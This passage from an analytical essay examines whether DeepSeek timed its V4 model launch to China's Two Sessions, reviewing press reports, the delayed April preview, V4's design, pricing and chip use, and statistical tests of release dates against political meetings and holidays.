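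When the preview came out on 24 April, reporters compared its timing with other events. Yicai Global's headline, *China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release*, emphasized the commercial rivalry. The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek unveils long-awaited low-cost AI model amid US-China tech tensions* (2026) noted that Donald Trump and Xi were due to meet in Beijing the following month.

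### The signal argument in four premises

Most writers who treated the March date as a signal did not set out their reasoning. Editor J came closest, calling V4 "a political message" because of the Two Sessions and adding that many people saw the timing as a strategic move to display self-reliance. A complete argument needs four premises:

1. DeepSeek planned to launch V4 in the week of 2 March.
2. It chose that week because of the Two Sessions.
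3. It meant the choice of week to show that China could do without American technology.
4. Officials wanted a launch that week, or approved it in advance.

If the first three premises are true, the date was a signal from DeepSeek. For it to be a signal from the government as well, the fourth must also be true. The argument is weaker than its individual premises because it needs all of them to be true. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the chance would be 51 per cent for the first three together and 41 per cent for all four.

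The reports by the Financial Times and Reuters are good evidence that DeepSeek planned to launch V4 in early March, though the long delay could make their sources look badly informed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026) reports that, according to the account Yuyuantantian, DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Huawei's chips. If that work was still far from finished in February, an early March launch was never realistic, but DeepSeek could still have planned one, since companies often make unrealistic plans.

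The evidence that DeepSeek chose the week for the meetings is much weaker. DeepSeek knew the dates in advance and had reason to want official attention, but it had reportedly been aiming for mid-February. After it missed that target, early March may simply have been the next date its engineers thought they could meet. DeepSeek could also have picked the Two Sessions as the next good occasion after missing the holiday, but no source reported this, and an ordinary two-week delay would have led to the same date.

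The best argument for the self-reliance reading is that DeepSeek kept V4 from Nvidia and AMD while Chinese chipmakers worked on it. This was unusual, and a company that didn't care about appearances would have had little reason to shut out the makers of the world's most popular AI chips. The best counterargument is that DeepSeek had commercial reasons to serve Huawei's users first, since many of its Chinese customers couldn't get Nvidia's newest chips. DeepSeek could also expect Nvidia's engineers to adapt their software quickly once the model was public. Even if DeepSeek did want to make a point about Chinese chips, it could have done so in any week of the year.

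Chinese officials probably wanted a good model that ran on Chinese chips, given the reported pressure on DeepSeek to use Ascend, but no outlet reported that they had asked for it by 3 March or any other date. Their pressure also seems to have been selective. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Chinese leaders had not pushed companies on their training methods as they had on hardware, so pressure over chips is weak evidence of pressure over the release date.

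The lack of a public trace does not support the argument, because a quiet request to any company, about any date, would leave none. Supporters can fairly reply that it does not rule out a request either, and that DeepSeek had strong reasons to agree to one.

### What the work with Huawei can support

DeepSeek did work with Huawei on V4. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that, hours after the April release, Huawei said in a livestream that its newest chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, had supported V4 from "day zero". Preparing software for a model before its release takes planning, which makes the reports of early access more believable. The collaboration also gives some support to the first premise, because DeepSeek probably wouldn't have involved chipmakers in February unless it expected to launch fairly soon. But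 it doesn't show that the launch was planned for the first week of March.

The collaboration bears most directly on self-reliance, but even there the evidence is mixed. In its technical report for V4, DeepSeek says it used both Nvidia and Huawei processors to test its method for spreading a mixture-of-experts model across many chips, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), on the website of DeepSeek's home city. If DeepSeek had mainly wanted to advertise its independence from Nvidia, it would probably have left Nvidia out or announced that it had trained the model on Chinese chips, but it did neither. It may have had no such independence to advertise, or it may have wanted customers to know that V4 ran well on both companies' processors.

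The collaboration does not support the second premise, that DeepSeek chose the week to coincide with the meetings. Huawei's engineers would have done the same work for a launch in February or April. EHangzhou called V4 a "symbolic break from Nvidia reliance" on 28 April, nearly seven weeks after the legislative session closed, so the political symbolism did not depend on the Two Sessions.

Early March was also not a particularly good time to show off Huawei's hardware. Even in April, DeepSeek could serve only a limited number of V4-Pro users because it was short of high-end computing power. Yicai Global reported that the company expected prices to fall in the second half of the year, once Huawei's new Ascend-based computing clusters were available in large numbers. If DeepSeek had wanted to show that China could run its best models at scale without Nvidia, it would have had a stronger case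 after the clusters arrived. A demonstration for politicians and journalists, however, would have needed far fewer chips than a service for paying customers.

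## The release of 24 April and the explanations for the delay

DeepSeek released the V4 preview around noon Beijing time on Friday 24 April, more than seven weeks after the reported date. Outsiders could now check what the Financial Times' sources had said about the model. DeepSeek did not explain the delay in its announcement, so outsiders still had to guess the reason.

### What DeepSeek released

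V4-Pro, the larger model, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both have a mixture-of-experts design, like Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Flash is less than half the size of V3.2, which had 671 billion parameters, yet its base version beats V3.2's on most of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report.

DeepSeek published the weights of both models under the MIT license, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. ChinaTalk pointed out that other Chinese developers had recently been moving away from open releases.

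Both models accept up to 1 million tokens, which DeepSeek made the default in all its official services. Texts this long normally require a lot of computation, because a model has to process its record of all the earlier text each time it produces a token. V4 reduces this work by compressing the record in two ways, which alternate from layer to layer. Some layers merge the entries for every four tokens into one and then use only the most relevant merged entries, up to 1,024 in Pro. The others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. The most recent 128 tokens also stay uncompressed to preserve their detail. According to the technical report, at 1 million tokens Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 per cent of its memory for this record.

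DeepSeek was unusually frank about how V4 compared with American models. It wrote that Pro fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. Pro had the top score among the compared models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but answered 57.9 per cent of the factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified correctly, against 75.6 per cent for Gemini. ChinaTalk's writers felt the overall gap was larger than DeepSeek estimated. DeepSeek's comparison left out GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released hours earlier.

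V4 was much cheaper than its American rivals. Gordon put the launch price of Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI, $25 at Anthropic and $4 for Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Flash cost $0.28. Yicai Global gave Pro's output price as 12 yuan, or $1.80, but may have confused it with the input price, which was close to that figure. DeepSeek then cut Pro's price by 75 per cent as a temporary offer and made the cut permanent on 22 May, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026).

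### Which chips trained V4 and which chips run it

The release established that V4 runs on Huawei's chips. It did not establish which chips DeepSeek had used to train it.

There is good evidence that V4 can run on Huawei chips for inference. On release day, Huawei said that V4 could run on its whole line of Ascend supernodes, which are clusters of chips that work together as one machine. Chow and Chen specified that the announcement concerned inference, and noted that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

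DeepSeek's technical report also gives results for the method that the company tested on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips, which lose time waiting for data from each other. DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups so that the chips can compute with one group while receiving data for the next. It reports that this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of the code.

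It is harder to establish which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Baptista reported that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, which it had used for V3 and R1. Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker, wrote at the end of April that Ascend chips had been used in training Flash, while Pro was still being adapted for training on Chinese chips. Gordon wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the new model, but DeepSeek's English announcement contains no such statement.

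The technical report suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips for much of the training. DeepSeek wrote its own replacement for Nvidia's standard matrix-multiplication library, and checked new routines against versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that had trained mainly on Ascend chips would have had less reason to do either. But these details don't show how DeepSeek divided the training between Nvidia and Ascend chips, or whether its Nvidia chips included the Blackwells that an American official had accused it of using.

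That official had also predicted that DeepSeek would publicly credit Huawei's chips with the training. In April, Huawei claimed the credit itself, and only for part of the smaller model's training. By July, there was also work on later stages of training, known as post-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training for V4 models on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. This is a more modest achievement than training V4 on Ascend from scratch, because post-training uses far less computation.

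Running V4 on Ascend also did little to ease DeepSeek's immediate shortage of high-end computing power. The company said the shortage was why Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash, and it expected relief only from Huawei's new clusters later in the year.

### How the Financial Times report compares with the outcome

| What the report said | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V4 would come out in the week of 2 March | Preview on 24 April | Date missed, though the plan may have been real |
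| DeepSeek worked with Huawei on V4 | Huawei described the collaboration on release day | Correct |
| DeepSeek worked with Cambricon on V4 | Other press reports, but nothing in DeepSeek's English announcement | Plausible |
| V4 would generate pictures and video | The preview produced only text | Wrong for the preview |

The mistake about pictures and video damages the sources' credibility more than the missed date does. A fault found the day before can delay a launch, but video generation takes months of work and its own training data, so anyone close to the engineers in late February should have known whether V4 had it.

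In the technical report, DeepSeek wrote that it was still "working on incorporating multimodal capabilities", meaning the ability to handle material other than text. Its log lists the first V4 model with vision, the experimental V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, on 21 August. DeepSeek says this model accepts images along with text, but the announcement doesn't mention generating images. The log lists no image or video generator up to mid-November.

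The sources may have been describing a plan that DeepSeek later cut back. Yicai Global mentioned speculation that a lack of computing power and money had delayed a multimodal version. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have been developing a separate image or video model that someone outside the team mistook for part of V4. In either case, the sources' information about the product was outdated or secondhand, and their information about the release date may have been too. They were right about Huawei, but people at a chipmaker could have known about that work without knowing what V4 could do or when DeepSeek would release it.

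### A state-linked explanation for the delay

On 26 April, the state-affiliated account Yuyuantantian attributed the delay to DeepSeek's months of software work for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Bloomberg, the post presented this work as a strategic move towards Chinese technology that DeepSeek had prioritised over an earlier release.

DeepSeek did adapt V4 to Ascend, and such work can take a long time. The company had reportedly lost months in 2025 trying to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips. But a developer can release a model for one type of chip and adapt it to another later. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* found that the main open-source programs for running models on Nvidia's chips handled V4-Pro well in its early days, even though DeepSeek had reportedly denied Nvidia early access. If V4 was otherwise ready in March, DeepSeek could have released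 it then and added support for Ascend in April.

DeepSeek may have chosen to wait so that Huawei's customers could use V4 from the first day. Waiting would have been a real sacrifice to support Chinese chips, whether for commercial reasons or to please officials. But Bloomberg's summary of the post cites industry analysts and nobody at DeepSeek, which had asked readers to rely only on its own accounts.

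The account also presented the missed date as a success. In early March, some writers had expected an on-time launch to demonstrate China's technological self-reliance, and by late April a launch seven weeks late was supposed to demonstrate the same thing. The launch date is not evidence of self-reliance if either outcome would have been taken as support for it.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *What DeepSeek V4's Sustained Delay Reveals About China's Hardware-Constrained AI Development Track* drew almost the opposite lesson, that the missed dates were starting to show the effect of US export controls on Chinese AI. The consultancy had earlier also seen political meaning in the date itself, calling the timing of a launch before the Two Sessions no accident.

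### Unfinished work, high expectations and scarce chips

DeepSeek's own documents better support a simpler explanation, that V4 wasn't finished. The technical report describes "notable instability challenges" during training. The model's error sometimes jumped, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only until the next jump. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, and the component that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse. To stop the jumps, DeepSeek sometimes used a slightly older copy of the parameters to assign tokens, and it capped the extreme values. Both measures worked, though DeepSeek admitted it didn't fully understand why.

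The report gives no date for this, and the engineers could have solved the problem long before February. After the main training run, they also trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them to train a single final model. A setback at any of these stages could have delayed the launch.

The strongest evidence that V4 was unfinished comes from the summer. DeepSeek improved Flash through further training without changing its design or size, and the cheaper model then beat the April preview of Pro in several independent tests, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). DeepSeek evidently released the preview well before it had got the most out of the design, so the models were probably even less ready in early March.

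High expectations could have made DeepSeek more cautious. Index.vn's *After 15 months of silence*, drawing on the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, says Liang's principle is to disclose nothing that falls short of expectations. A mediocre successor to R1 would have attracted a lot of criticism, and the preview did disappoint some people. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) said that V4 had "landed flat" after "sky-high" expectations and did not obviously beat its best Chinese rivals.

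This explanation is hard to separate from unfinished engineering, because developers judge whether a model is finished against some standard. Liang cannot have been insisting on a world-leading model, because DeepSeek admitted when it released the preview that the model was months behind. He may have set a lower standard, or decided that waiting longer would do more harm than a lukewarm reception.

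DeepSeek confirmed that it was short of computing power, but only for serving customers. That shortage doesn't explain why the preview came out in April instead of March, because it was just as much a problem in April. A shortage of chips for training would explain the delay better, since DeepSeek would have needed longer to train the model and to recover from failed runs. DeepSeek has published nothing that shows whether it had such a shortage.

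Several of these causes probably worked together, and none of them depends on DeepSeek having cared about the Two Sessions. Unfinished work is the best supported explanation. The Ascend work may well have added to the delay, because DeepSeek's engineers had limited chips and hours, and it took time from improving the model. Both governments could then have affected the date without choosing it, Beijing by encouraging the use of Huawei's chips and Washington by restricting the supply of Nvidia's.

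### What people read into 24 April

The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* called the timing of the 24 April release "deliberate" because it came about a year after R1. But R1 was fifteen months old by then, and DeepSeek had not released a new model on the actual anniversary in January. The article offered no other evidence that the timing was deliberate.

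DeepSeek had settled on an approximate release date well before GPT-5.5 came out. On 10 April, CnTechPost relayed a report that Liang had told employees to expect the launch in late April. Yicai Global's headline connected the two releases, and DeepSeek could have moved its own by a day or two in response to GPT-5.5. But releasing V4 straight after a stronger American model was an odd way to seek attention, unless DeepSeek wanted people to compare the prices.

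Batycka, in *DeepSeek Releases V4 on Huawei Chips*, connected the release with a White House accusation that China was stealing American AI, and the headline placed both events on the same day. According to Gordon, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, had made the accusation in a memo on Thursday 23 April. Noon on Friday in Beijing was midnight in Washington, so the two events were at most a day apart. DeepSeek could not have prepared two large models and a long technical report in that time, but it could have held a finished release until a suitable moment. The announcement does not mention the memo.

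Writers connected the 24 April release date, which had nothing to do with the Two Sessions, with an anniversary, a rival's launch and a diplomatic quarrel. Other commentary did not depend on the date. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) argued that V4 might change the geopolitics of AI even though it trailed American models on benchmarks.

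### The official version in August

DeepSeek also missed the mid-July date it had promised for the official version, which, according to TechNode, was meant to perform better in mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported that the official Flash came out on 31 July, without Pro. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4 Flash API into public beta* (2026) added that the update was at first available only to developers, while DeepSeek's app and website kept the older models.

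Pro followed on 13 August. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a post dated 12 August, Willison (2026) reported finding the model on OpenRouter before any obvious announcement from DeepSeek. The one-day difference may be due only to time zones, since the "0813" in the model's name matches the official date in China. DeepSeek described the release as a major upgrade for agents, and Reuters presented it as an attempt to regain ground from Chinese rivals.

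Those rivals had advanced during the delay. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported that the official Pro scored 53 in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, level with GLM-5.2 but behind two other Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and several American ones.

The fall in prices that DeepSeek had predicted in April hadn't happened either. DeepSeek (2026) announced new rates from 17 August, Beijing time, with a 50 per cent discount outside peak hours. At peak times, a million tokens of output from Pro rose from 6 yuan to 27, slightly more than the launch price before the 75 per cent cut. The price of input that DeepSeek had already processed and stored rose twelvefold, from 0.025 yuan to 0.3. The peak hours covered most of the Chinese working day, which suggests that DeepSeek was still short of computing power almost four months after the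 preview, though it may simply have wanted more revenue.

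## DeepSeek's release dates set against the political calendar

The reported V4 launch around the Two Sessions can't establish a pattern, because it is a single case and it didn't happen. If DeepSeek does time releases to political meetings, they should fall near those meetings more often than expected by chance.

### Twenty releases and two meetings

The news log on DeepSeek's developer site has 20 dated entries, from 25 July 2024 to 13 November 2026. The table below lists them alongside the Two Sessions, with the number of days from each release to the start of the next public holiday. The holiday dates for 2025 come from the State Council's notice for that year, and those for 2026 from Ikky in China's *China Public Holidays 2026* (2025).

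| Date | Release or meeting | Next public holiday | Days until it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2024 | New features for developers | Mid-Autumn Festival | 52 |
| 2 August 2024 | Context caching | Mid-Autumn Festival | 44 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Mid-Autumn Festival | 10 |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite | New Year's Day | 42 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | New Year's Day | 22 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New Year's Day | 6 |
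| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek app | Lunar New Year | 13 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | Lunar New Year | 8 |
| *4–11 March 2025* | *Two Sessions* | | |
| 25 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Qingming Festival | 10 |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | Dragon Boat Festival | 3 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | National Day | 41 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1 update | National Day | 9 |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | National Day | 2 |
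| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | New Year's Day | 31 |
| *4–12 March 2026* | *Two Sessions* | | |
| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | Labour Day | 7 |
| 13 August 2026 | Official V4-Pro | Mid-Autumn Festival | 43 |
| 21 August 2026 | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Mid-Autumn Festival | 35 |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Mid-Autumn Festival | 15 |
| 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 | New Year's Day | 76 |
| 13 November 2026 | App functions for developers | New Year's Day | 49 |

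None of the 20 release dates falls during the Two Sessions. How much that means depends on how many would fall there by chance.

The meetings lasted eight days in 2025 and nine in 2026, counting the first and last days. Those 17 days make up 2.0 per cent of the 842 days the log covers. If 20 releases were made on random dates, an average of 20 × 17/842, or about 0.4, would fall during the meetings. The chance that none would is (1 − 17/842)²⁰, or about 0.67.

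The lack of releases during the Two Sessions is therefore what one would expect if DeepSeek ignores the meetings, but it would also be unsurprising if DeepSeek favours them. Even if DeepSeek were three times as likely to release something on a day during the meetings as chance alone would make it, there would still be about a 29 per cent chance of no releases on those days. The release record is evidence against a strong habit, such as a release at every meeting, but hardly anyone has claimed that.

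Hits would have been more informative, but only if there had been several. Chance alone would produce at least one hit in about a third of such logs and at least two in 6 per cent. The probability would fall below 1 per cent only for at least three hits, which DeepSeek would have needed within two years of meetings.

The calculation treats every day as equally likely, but DeepSeek made 19 of the 20 releases on weekdays and none on a public holiday. If only non-holiday weekdays count, the meetings take up 2.3 per cent of the period, and the chance that no release falls during them drops slightly, to 62 per cent.

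A more serious problem is that the releases differ in importance and are not independent. A minister might mention a new flagship model but would be unlikely to mention context caching, which makes repeated input cheaper. Counting only V3, R1, V3.2 and the two launches of V4 leaves five releases, and five random dates would all miss the meetings nine times in ten. The 2026 meetings also fell in a gap of almost five months while DeepSeek was working on V4, so the lack of a release that March reflects one late model rather than separate decisions to avoid the Two Sessions.

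The Financial Times report also pointed to a launch just before the meetings, on 2 or 3 March, which the test above would have counted as a miss. Including the seven days before each opening brings the total to 31 days, or 3.7 per cent of the period. The expected number of hits rises to 0.74 and the chance of none falls to 47 per cent, but there are still no hits in the log.

If V4 had come out on time, this wider test would have had one hit. But 20 random dates would produce at least one hit 53 per cent of the time, so that release would have added almost nothing to the statistical case for political timing.

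### The open-source week of February 2025

The log also omits the best candidate for a release timed to the Two Sessions. On 21 February 2025, DeepSeek announced on X that it would publish five code repositories the following week, one a day, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek announces open source initiative and revealed FlashMLA model* (2025). The first came out on Monday 24 February and the last on Friday 28 February, four days before the advisory body's session opened. The announcement came four days after Liang's meeting with Xi Jinping.

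The repositories contained tools that DeepSeek used to train and run its models, including a file system and software for spreading a model's work over many chips. Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) covered the week favorably on its last day. Lou Qinjian then praised DeepSeek's open-source approach at his press conference on 4 March. Someone looking for evidence of a politically timed launch could find some support in these events.

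The story has problems, however. The first tool, FlashMLA, speeds up text generation on Nvidia's Hopper chips, an odd choice for a display of Chinese self-reliance. R1 had also brought DeepSeek many new users among developers only a month earlier, which gave it an ordinary reason to publish its tools then. The week ended before the meetings began, so it counts as a hit only in the wider test.

The wider window opens on 25 February, a day after the open-source week began. Counted as a single event, the week falls within the window only if it is dated by its end. If each repository is counted separately, four releases fall within it.

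| Releases counted | Days counted as a hit | Expected hits | Actual hits | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 in the log | Meetings and the week before | 0.7 | 0 | 100% |
| Log plus the open-source week, dated 24 February | Meetings and the week before | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| Log plus the open-source week, dated 28 February | Meetings and the week before | 0.8 | 1 | 55% |
| Log plus five separate repositories | Meetings and the week before | 0.9 | 4 | 1% |
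| The 20 in the log | Meetings and two weeks on either side | 1.7 | 1 | 84% |

The 1 per cent figure is wrong because the formula only works if DeepSeek chose each date independently. DeepSeek chose one week and filled it with five releases, so the open-source week counts as one hit, which is about what chance would give.

In the last row, which adds two weeks on both sides of the meetings, V3-0324 counts as a hit because it falls on the final day of the 2025 window. But the wider window covers 73 days, so random dates would usually produce a hit too.

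DeepSeek's other lists include different releases. The change log for developers has 19 dates in the same period. It adds the official V4-Flash of 31 July 2026, leaves out R1-Lite and the app, and dates V3-0324 a day earlier. A news page on the company's main website, DeepSeek (2026), has only four releases, from V3.1-Terminus (the September 2025 update) to the V4 preview. All three lists omit DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for mathematical proofs that came out on 27 November 2025, according to United Nations University's *Inside DeepSeek's End-of-Year AI Breakthrough* (2025). None of these differences places a release during the Two Sessions, but so few releases are expected to fall then that one more omitted release could change the result.

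### Releases before public holidays

A less political theory is that DeepSeek releases its work just before public holidays. Lim suggested this explanation for the Chinese models released in January 2025. It is plausible because a team wants to finish before everyone goes home.

Four of the 20 releases in the log (V3, R1-0528, V3.2-Exp and the V4 preview) came in the seven days before a public holiday, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek times its releases to holidays. Fifteen public holidays began during the period, including the two in the autumn of 2024. The weeks before them cover 104 days after allowing for one overlap, or 12.4 per cent of the period, so random dates would put about 2.5 releases in those weeks. Four or more would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

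The theory fits the dates much better if the window is ten days instead of seven. R1, V2.5, V3-0324 and the V3.1 update then also count as hits, bringing the total to eight, compared with 3.5 expected by chance. The probability of getting at least eight by chance is about 1.4 per cent. However, V2.5 and V3-0324 both fall exactly on the tenth day. Using the change log's date for V3-0324 excludes it and raises the probability to 4.5 per cent. There was also no particular reason to choose ten days before looking at the dates, and anyone who tries several windows will tend to find one that seems to support the theory.

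A better test is to look at Lunar New Year and National Day, when staff leave for a week or more and the rush to finish beforehand should be greatest. Five of these holidays began during the period. Random release dates would put an average of 0.8 releases in the seven days before them, and there was one, V3.2-Exp. R1 missed that window by a day. DeepSeek may still hurry to finish work before holidays, but the evidence is not strong, though it is somewhat better than the evidence for the Two Sessions.

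Several release dates also fit a different pattern, falling on or near US holidays. Raschka noted in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that V3 and V3.2 both arrived over major US holidays. V3 came out the day after Christmas and V3.2 on the Monday after Thanksgiving. DeepSeekMath-V2, which is missing from the log, came out on Thanksgiving Day. R1 came out on the day of the 2025 inauguration, which was also Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a US public holiday.

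V3 came out on 26 December, just after Christmas and just before China's New Year's Day holiday on 1 January. That date fits both the theory that DeepSeek wanted to catch American rivals off guard and the theory that its engineers wanted a day off.

### The cases from 2023 to 2026

Statistics of this kind don't account for what people knew or wrote about each launch, so the next table compares the individual cases. For contrast, it includes the official V4-Pro, whose date nobody prominently linked to politics.

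| Launch | Political event | Claimed link | Evidence of intent | Commercial motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Mate 60 Pro, 29 August 2023 | Gina Raimondo's visit to China | A deliberate embarrassment for Washington | Huawei began sales almost four weeks before its launch event | Leaks and Apple's coming iPhone | First batch sold out within an hour |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Trump's inauguration and Li Qiang's symposium | A "calculated move" against American confidence | None public | Finishing before the holiday | Markets fell a week later |
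| QwQ-32B and Manus, 6 March 2025 | Two Sessions | None prominent | None public | Competing with R1 | Alibaba's shares rose, as did the market |
| Seedance 2.0, Qwen 3.5 and others, February 2026 | Two Sessions, about two weeks after the last launches | None prominent | None for the meetings | Holiday users and fear of V4 | Seedance caused a sensation and a copyright dispute |
| DeepSeek V4, expected 2 or 3 March 2026 | Two Sessions | A display of self-reliance | None beyond the reported date | Catching up after rivals' launches | No release |
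| V4 preview, 24 April 2026 | White House memo and coming Trump–Xi meeting | The Next Web called the date "deliberate" because of R1 | Liang had reportedly told staff to expect late April | Price competition | Low prices, mixed reception |
| Official V4-Pro, 13 August 2026 | None prominent | None prominent | DeepSeek had announced mid-July | Regaining ground on Chinese rivals | About four weeks late |

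Huawei's case is the only one with good evidence that a company moved a launch to an unusual date, and even that evidence doesn't show that it did so because of Raimondo. For the V4 preview, the evidence of intent concerns only the date, not the reason for choosing it. If Liang told staff to expect a late-April release, DeepSeek planned the timing, as any company about to launch a large model would.

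Each release could have had a commercial motive. In August, Reuters described DeepSeek as expanding its hiring, computing capacity and fundraising. Those are strong reasons to want a finished product on sale, although they explain the month of release better than the exact day. In any of the other cases, DeepSeek could also have had a political motive, and the two motives would often have favored the same date.

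The political events in the table also have little in common. They include a minister's visit, an inauguration, a consultation with the premier, a legislative session and a memo. With so many kinds of event, a match is easy to find. Suppose, for illustration, that 25 prominent events a year each make three days look politically significant, with no overlap. Those days would cover about a fifth of the year, and about four of 20 releases on random dates would fall on one of them. The chance that none did would be about 1 per cent.

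The reported March launch of V4 avoids part of this problem because the press named the political event beforehand, whereas the accusations about R1 came afterwards. But the forecast named only one event and one week, so it would have been weak evidence even if DeepSeek had met the date.

The same caution applies to the 2027 meetings. DeepSeek has averaged nearly nine entries a year in its log. At that rate, at least one would fall during the Two Sessions or in the week before in about one year out of three by chance alone.
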